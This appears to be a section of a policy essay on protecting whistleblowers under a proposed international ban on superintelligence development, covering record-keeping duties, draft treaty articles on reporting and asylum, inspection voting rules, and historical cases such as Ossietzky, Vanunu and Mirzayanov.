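A duty to keep records is the least intrusive counter-measure. Legislators could require AI companies to preserve training logs, access lists, the working records of AI agents and written reasons for every dismissal. Storage would cost little: if 10,000 agents each produced a million tokens of text a day, a year's output would take up about 15 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The records would reveal less about models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI itself has published findings that Astra is harder to monitor.

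The duty to keep records would have to cover managers' messages as well as those of their staff. Google let employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours while it was facing an antitrust suit from Epic Games, and in 2023 the judge allowed the jury to assume that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. In a secret laboratory, managers would destroy the records or never create them. But missing logs are easier to prove than a forbidden capability, so prosecutors might win convictions for the missing logs when they could not show what the model could do.

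Legislators could also protect contact with evaluators, which would address the weakness Bullock identified. A statute could name or license outside bodies and treat a confidential report to one of them as a report to the government. Bullock's doubts would have much less force if evaluators had to pass security checks, owed the company a duty of confidentiality and faced penalties for leaks than if any self-described safety organisation qualified. Staff would need to be able to speak to evaluators without a manager's approval, since seeking approval would reveal the conversation to the company. Whether such a law would have helped Korbak, Balesni and Wang depends on facts that OpenAI has not released, including what they told Greenblatt, who worked at neither METR nor a government agency.

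Shifting the burden of proof to the employer, as European Union law already does, would address Beiermeister's difficulty. The company would have to produce its investigation and show how it had treated others for the same conduct. Employers fairly object that a thief could delay dismissal by filing a report first. To prevent this from putting secrets at risk, a judge or an independent reviewer could suspend the employee's access to sensitive systems, with full pay continuing, while examining the company's evidence. The company could then protect its secrets at once, but it could no longer decide alone, and without giving reasons, that a critic was a leaker.

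## When the violator is a state: reporting across borders

A criminal ban depends on prosecutors who are willing to enforce it. If a secret laboratory belongs to the government, the prosecutors answer to the people who ordered the work. The police will not search the building, and officials can classify the project, which makes revealing it a crime. Chinese law punishes giving state secrets to foreigners with up to life in prison, or death in the worst cases. American law also allows both penalties for passing defence information to a foreign government. A private laboratory under a government's protection is almost as safe from punishment. Other countries can charge its founders, but China, for example, does not extradite its own citizens.

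In the five-step argument, a state violator undermines safe reporting (step 4) and action on the report (step 5). An engineer in the state's laboratory needs to report to someone abroad, and she may need somewhere to live afterwards. Other governments would have to provide a place to report and a place to live.

### Articles IX and X of the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues address the problem in two articles of their draft. Article IX would require each country to penalise restricted research severely enough to deter it, and to set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. A government with a secret project could pass such a law and never apply it to itself, so the article adds foreign checks. The United States and China would interview people who had done restricted research or now work close to it, and would track their employment.

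The precedent for tracking researchers is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. It offered them salaries, which is probably a better way to stay in contact with researchers than surveillance.

A serious weakness of Article IX is that it lets a researcher's own government oversee her interviews to make sure nobody mistreats her. She is unlikely to describe her government's crimes with one of its officials in the room. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that countries could treat deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An international court could then try officials whose own prosecutors protect them, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court.

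Article X covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials who give credible information in good faith about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It also covers relatives and close associates who help them or are in danger because of them. Governments would have to protect them from dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment, violence and restrictions on movement. Confidentiality agreements could not block a report. Each country would run a reporting channel connected to an international one. People could report anonymously, and revealing a protected name would violate the agreement. Countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Nuclear inspections have no equivalent, and Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from her own government.

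If a report leads the governing council to order an inspection, the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other countries may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. This works fairly well for hardware, because nobody can carry 10,000 chips out unnoticed, but badly for software. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy that in about 27 minutes. Inspectors might find the chips but no model, and would then depend on the whistleblower to tell them where a copy had gone.

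### Who can block an inspection

The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, the two countries best able to run a secret project. Either country could veto an inspection of itself unless the council's rules excluded the accused country from the vote.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same whistleblower clauses but a different council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected countries, and a majority can approve an inspection. Eight elected members could therefore send inspectors over the objections of all five permanent ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because an inspection that a member requests goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council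 votes to stop it. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments are apparently reluctant to accuse each other formally, even under a favourable voting rule.

The United States and China may join only if inspections require consensus, which would let either country veto them. A veto would also be evidence of guilt. In the earlier example, one report raised the chance of guilt to 29 per cent. If a guilty government is three times as likely as an innocent one to veto an inspection, a veto raises that chance to 55 per cent. The other side could respond with sanctions or leave the agreement, but it still would not have inspected the building.

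An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), offers much less. It would have countries establish "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers but does not define them. Civilian developers, but not military ones, would have to share evidence of dangerous work through an international channel. Countries would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto.

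| Draft | Protection for whistleblowers | Asylum | Approval of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | "Appropriate protections" | Not mentioned | Left to later negotiation |
| Scher and colleagues | Detailed; includes relatives | Yes, with families | Consensus of a council that starts with two members |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Nearly the same | Yes, with families | Majority of a 15-member council |

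### Getting a message out

Baker and colleagues explain that encrypted messaging and anonymous browsing do not protect whistleblowers who may be under video surveillance or whose computers the state has tampered with. They therefore want staff to make routine visits to an office that the inspectors control.

They also describe a way for an employee to check her employer's declarations there without leaking secrets. The employer loads the relevant documents onto a computer. Representatives of both sides stay in the room but cannot see the screen. The employer knows that the inspectors have not read its code, and the employee can point out a false entry without her employer seeing what she looked at. The two sides would agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, so employees could tell their employer if an inspector pressed them for trade secrets.

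Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both whistleblower programmes and interviews as "High", and estimate that governments could have the whistleblower programmes ready in less than a year. These programmes would include asylum guarantees and channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. A "High" rating seems right for renting an office and training its staff, but it is too optimistic for the channels, which depend on the suspected government letting its researchers visit the office.

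### Citizens as inspectors

The idea of asking people to report their own governments dates from the late 1950s, when Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman proposed it independently. In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), Melman estimated that secretly building the 200 to 400 missiles needed to devastate a large country would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. A single defector could expose the effort. He wanted disarmament treaties to make reporting every citizen's duty and to guarantee protection for those who reported, including help moving abroad.

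His study commissioned opinion polls in six countries. The share of people who said they would report someone secretly making forbidden weapons ranged from 50 per cent in Britain to 83 per cent in Japan. Scientists and engineers supported the proposals more strongly than the general public did. However, Portnoy (1971) noted in *Arms Control Procedure* that the pollsters had asked about "someone" in the respondent's country, and many people may not have imagined that this could be their own government.

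Even without that flaw, people overestimate their own courage. In the experiment by Bocchiaro and colleagues, the share of students who predicted that they would report was about seven times the share who did. If the same ratio applied here, the British figure would fall from 50 to about 7 per cent. That would still be thousands of people in a missile programme of Melman's size. But a secret AI project with 150 staff working for two years would have only about ten willing reporters, and probably fewer because the government would not hire at random.

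Melman thought that the Soviet government, which ruled by terror, could compel silence even from people who resented the work, and that inspectors there would have to rely almost entirely on themselves.

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a world disarmament authority in *World Peace Through World Law*. They tried to give "citizen inspectors" protection under international law, according to WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*. Some plans included payments, according to Bansak (2012). The physicist Leo Szilard imagined offices where a person could bring his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Johan Galtung, a peace researcher, wanted a radio transmitter in every home, tuned to the inspectors' frequency. Portnoy preferred ordinary mail. Inspectors would send themselves test letters from all over the country, and any that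 went missing would suggest government interference.

He proposed trying this on missiles with several warheads, because a satellite photograph could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The 1972 arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union did not limit such warheads, and relied on satellites and other remote monitoring to verify the limits they did set.

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, revived the idea in the 1990s as "societal verification". In a text posted online by the disarmament group LASG, he argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each country to make reporting violations a right and a duty under its own law. According to Transcend's *Protecting Whistleblowers*, the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, drafted by campaigners, would give people who report violations a right of asylum. No nuclear-armed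 state has adopted the convention.

More recent work, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification*, applies the term mainly to satellite images, social media and other open data, which analysts can study from abroad at no personal risk. But analysts cannot tell from satellite images what an ordinary-looking data centre is computing, so this approach cannot replace an engineer inside it.

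### Three people who exposed their governments

In March 1929 the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne*, edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article by the aviation writer Walter Kreiser with evidence that the German army was secretly building an air force. The Treaty of Versailles forbade this, and the treaty was part of German law. In 1931 Germany's highest court nevertheless sentenced both men to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets. Kreiser fled to France, but Ossietzky stayed and served about seven months before an amnesty freed him. The Nazis arrested him in 1933 and sent him to concentration camps. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died under police guard in 1938.

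Ossietzky could not have gone to the Allied inspectors, because they had left Germany in 1927. In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to reopen his case, citing the old court's view that citizens who want a law enforced must turn to their own authorities and never to foreign governments. That rule leaves a whistleblower with no effective recourse when those authorities are breaking the law.

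Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. In 1986 he gave the *Sunday Times* about 60 photographs, from which experts concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he had no violation of it to report. Before the story appeared, Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and shipped him home. A court sentenced him to 18 years, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Norway agreed in 2017 to let him join his wife there, but Israel has refused to let him leave.

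Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a weapons institute in Moscow, revealed in 1992 that the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, now known as Novichok, while his government was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The ban did not take effect until 1997. The authorities jailed him and tried him in secret for disclosing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994 after scientists abroad protested. He later moved to the United States.

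Other governments did little with Vil Mirzayanov's information about Novichok nerve agents. In 2009 the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid discussing his book on the subject, according to a leaked cable. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, the year after attackers used one against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury.

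| Person | Was the programme already banned? | Punishment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ossietzky | Yes, by treaty and German law | Prison; later concentration camps | Rearmament continued |
| Vanunu | No | 18 years in prison; still cannot leave Israel | Better outside estimates; the programme continued |
| Mirzayanov | Not yet | Arrest and a secret trial; case dropped | The agents joined the treaty's list 27 years later |

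None of the three disclosures stopped the programme it exposed. Ossietzky's was the only one about something already illegal, and he fared worst, although mainly because of the Nazis. An international ban therefore does little to help a whistleblower unless it comes with protection and somebody to receive the report.

People remember these men partly because their governments punished them, so the cases may exaggerate how badly reporting goes. Reporting went better in 2002, when an exile group revealed Iran's secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The group was already abroad, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had the authority to follow up. Its inspectors visited the plant within about six months.

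### Families and closed borders

Asylum helps only whistleblowers who can leave their country. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are already outside their country and have a well-founded fear of persecution. Scher and colleagues accept that the convention may need amending to cover AI whistleblowers. They point to a 1949 law that let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. Neither law helped people get out of their own country.

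Embassies and consulates do not always protect people who seek refuge in them. The Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi lived in the American embassy in Beijing for about a year after the 1989 crackdown before China let him leave the country. In 2012 Wang Lijun, a Chinese police chief with evidence about a murder, spent about a day in an American consulate, left in the custody of Chinese officials and later received a 15-year sentence.

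A government can retaliate against a whistleblower who has left the country by punishing relatives who stayed behind. In 2018 Chinese authorities detained about two dozen relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, a journalist in the United States who reported on the repression of Uyghurs. Article X would forbid this, but it would rely on the government holding the relatives to comply.

If every researcher visits the inspectors' office on the same schedule, most whistleblowers should never need to flee. An engineer can report the project during her visit without standing out and then go home to her family, with asylum as a fallback in case someone exposes her. On a small project, though, the leaders might work out who talked from what the inspectors asked next.

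Article X treats restricting a whistleblower's movement as retaliation, but it would not cover a government that confiscated every AI researcher's passport in advance, because that government would not be retaliating against anyone. A treaty could close this gap by guaranteeing that researchers in restricted fields may travel with their families.

The United Nations tried something similar in Iraq. In 2002 the Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without a government observer, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, said that his team would not act as a defection agency, and it had taken nobody abroad by the time war began in March 2003. Many Iraqi scientists at first refused to speak without a witness. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons programme, so their refusals were evidence that they were afraid,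 not that they were hiding one.

### False defectors and pretexts for war

A government could send a false defector to discredit real ones or to provoke a fruitless inspection. Fear of false defectors can do as much harm as the defectors themselves. When Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer, defected to the United States in 1964, the CIA suspected he was a plant and held him in solitary confinement for about three years before deciding that he was genuine. An engineer who knows of this case might reasonably hesitate to trust a foreign government that offers to take her in.

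Sometimes the government that receives a report is too willing to believe it. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The American government used his story to justify the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 he admitted he had made it up.

Portnoy thought an international body could filter out most bad reports, and cited the European Commission on Human Rights as a model. The Commission had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953 and rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused government for a response. Only about 18, or one in 250, went on to a court or a committee of ministers. He suggested passing reports to the accused country's rival, which could check them against its own intelligence. That would catch mistakes, but the rival is also the government most likely to misuse the power to judge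 reports.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes safeguards against countries using reports as a pretext. It allows sabotage or military strikes against a superintelligence project, normally as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. It forbids using such attacks to seize territory or change a regime, and requires the attacker to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. But the council's review can come after the attack. If the attacker sits on the council, which works by consensus, the review may produce no decision.

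An innocent country's best defence against a false report is to open the site to inspectors and show that the story is false. That defence doesn't always work. Iraq was invaded even though inspectors had found no mobile laboratories there. The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet, makes the opposite complaint about citizen reporting, arguing that the political response to cheating matters more than detecting it and that the US State Department's record is poor, as with North Korea's nuclear weapons. Both failures occur after the report, so better whistleblower rules would not fix either.

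### Would governments give up secrecy?

Under Article X, the United States would promise not to prosecute an American who told Chinese officials about a secret American AI project, and China would promise the same in reverse. It is hard to imagine either government agreeing to this in 2026. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their draft partly because other countries might see them as paying citizens to defect.

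Governments have endorsed such ideas in principle before. In 1960, a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would let the whole population report disarmament violations to an international agency. Khrushchev said he was ready to sign "at any time", but he risked nothing by saying so because nobody had presented him with a treaty.

More convincing evidence comes from treaties in which rivals did give up secrets. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors monitor the gates of missile factories for 13 years. Portnoy argued that satellites had already made much military secrecy obsolete, and that each side benefited when the other knew something about its forces. The argument is weaker for AI because someone who sees a rival's training method can copy it, whereas counting missiles does not teach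 anyone how to build them.

Governments might accept a narrower exemption that lets engineers report only in person, only to approved inspectors, and without revealing the project's methods. Portnoy recommended starting citizen reporting as a supplement to other inspections and relying on it more as trust grew. This gradual approach is sensible for missiles, but it may be too slow for AI if the danger is as close as supporters of a ban believe.

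### Travel limits and talks in 2025 and 2026

China has already restricted the movements of some people in its AI industry. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. They reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain executives to gain leverage. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and say whom they had met when they returned. *The Information* reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, and that the company's parent was holding some of their passports. A year later, according to the *Financial Times*, China barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

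These reports concern a limited number of people, and none describes the restrictions as a measure against whistleblowers, but the restrictions would still obstruct a whistleblower. A researcher without a passport cannot claim asylum abroad, and one who has to account for every meeting cannot easily visit a foreign inspector.

The United States also makes such contact harder. Americans with security clearances have to report foreign travel, and in May 2025 the State Department announced that it would revoke the visas of some Chinese students, including those studying in "critical fields".

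The two governments have begun talks, but on other subjects. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its own account that AI should always remain under human control. Neither leader is reported to have mentioned whistleblowers, asylum or researchers' freedom to travel. The incident channel runs between officials, so an engineer would have to persuade her own government to pass on her message.
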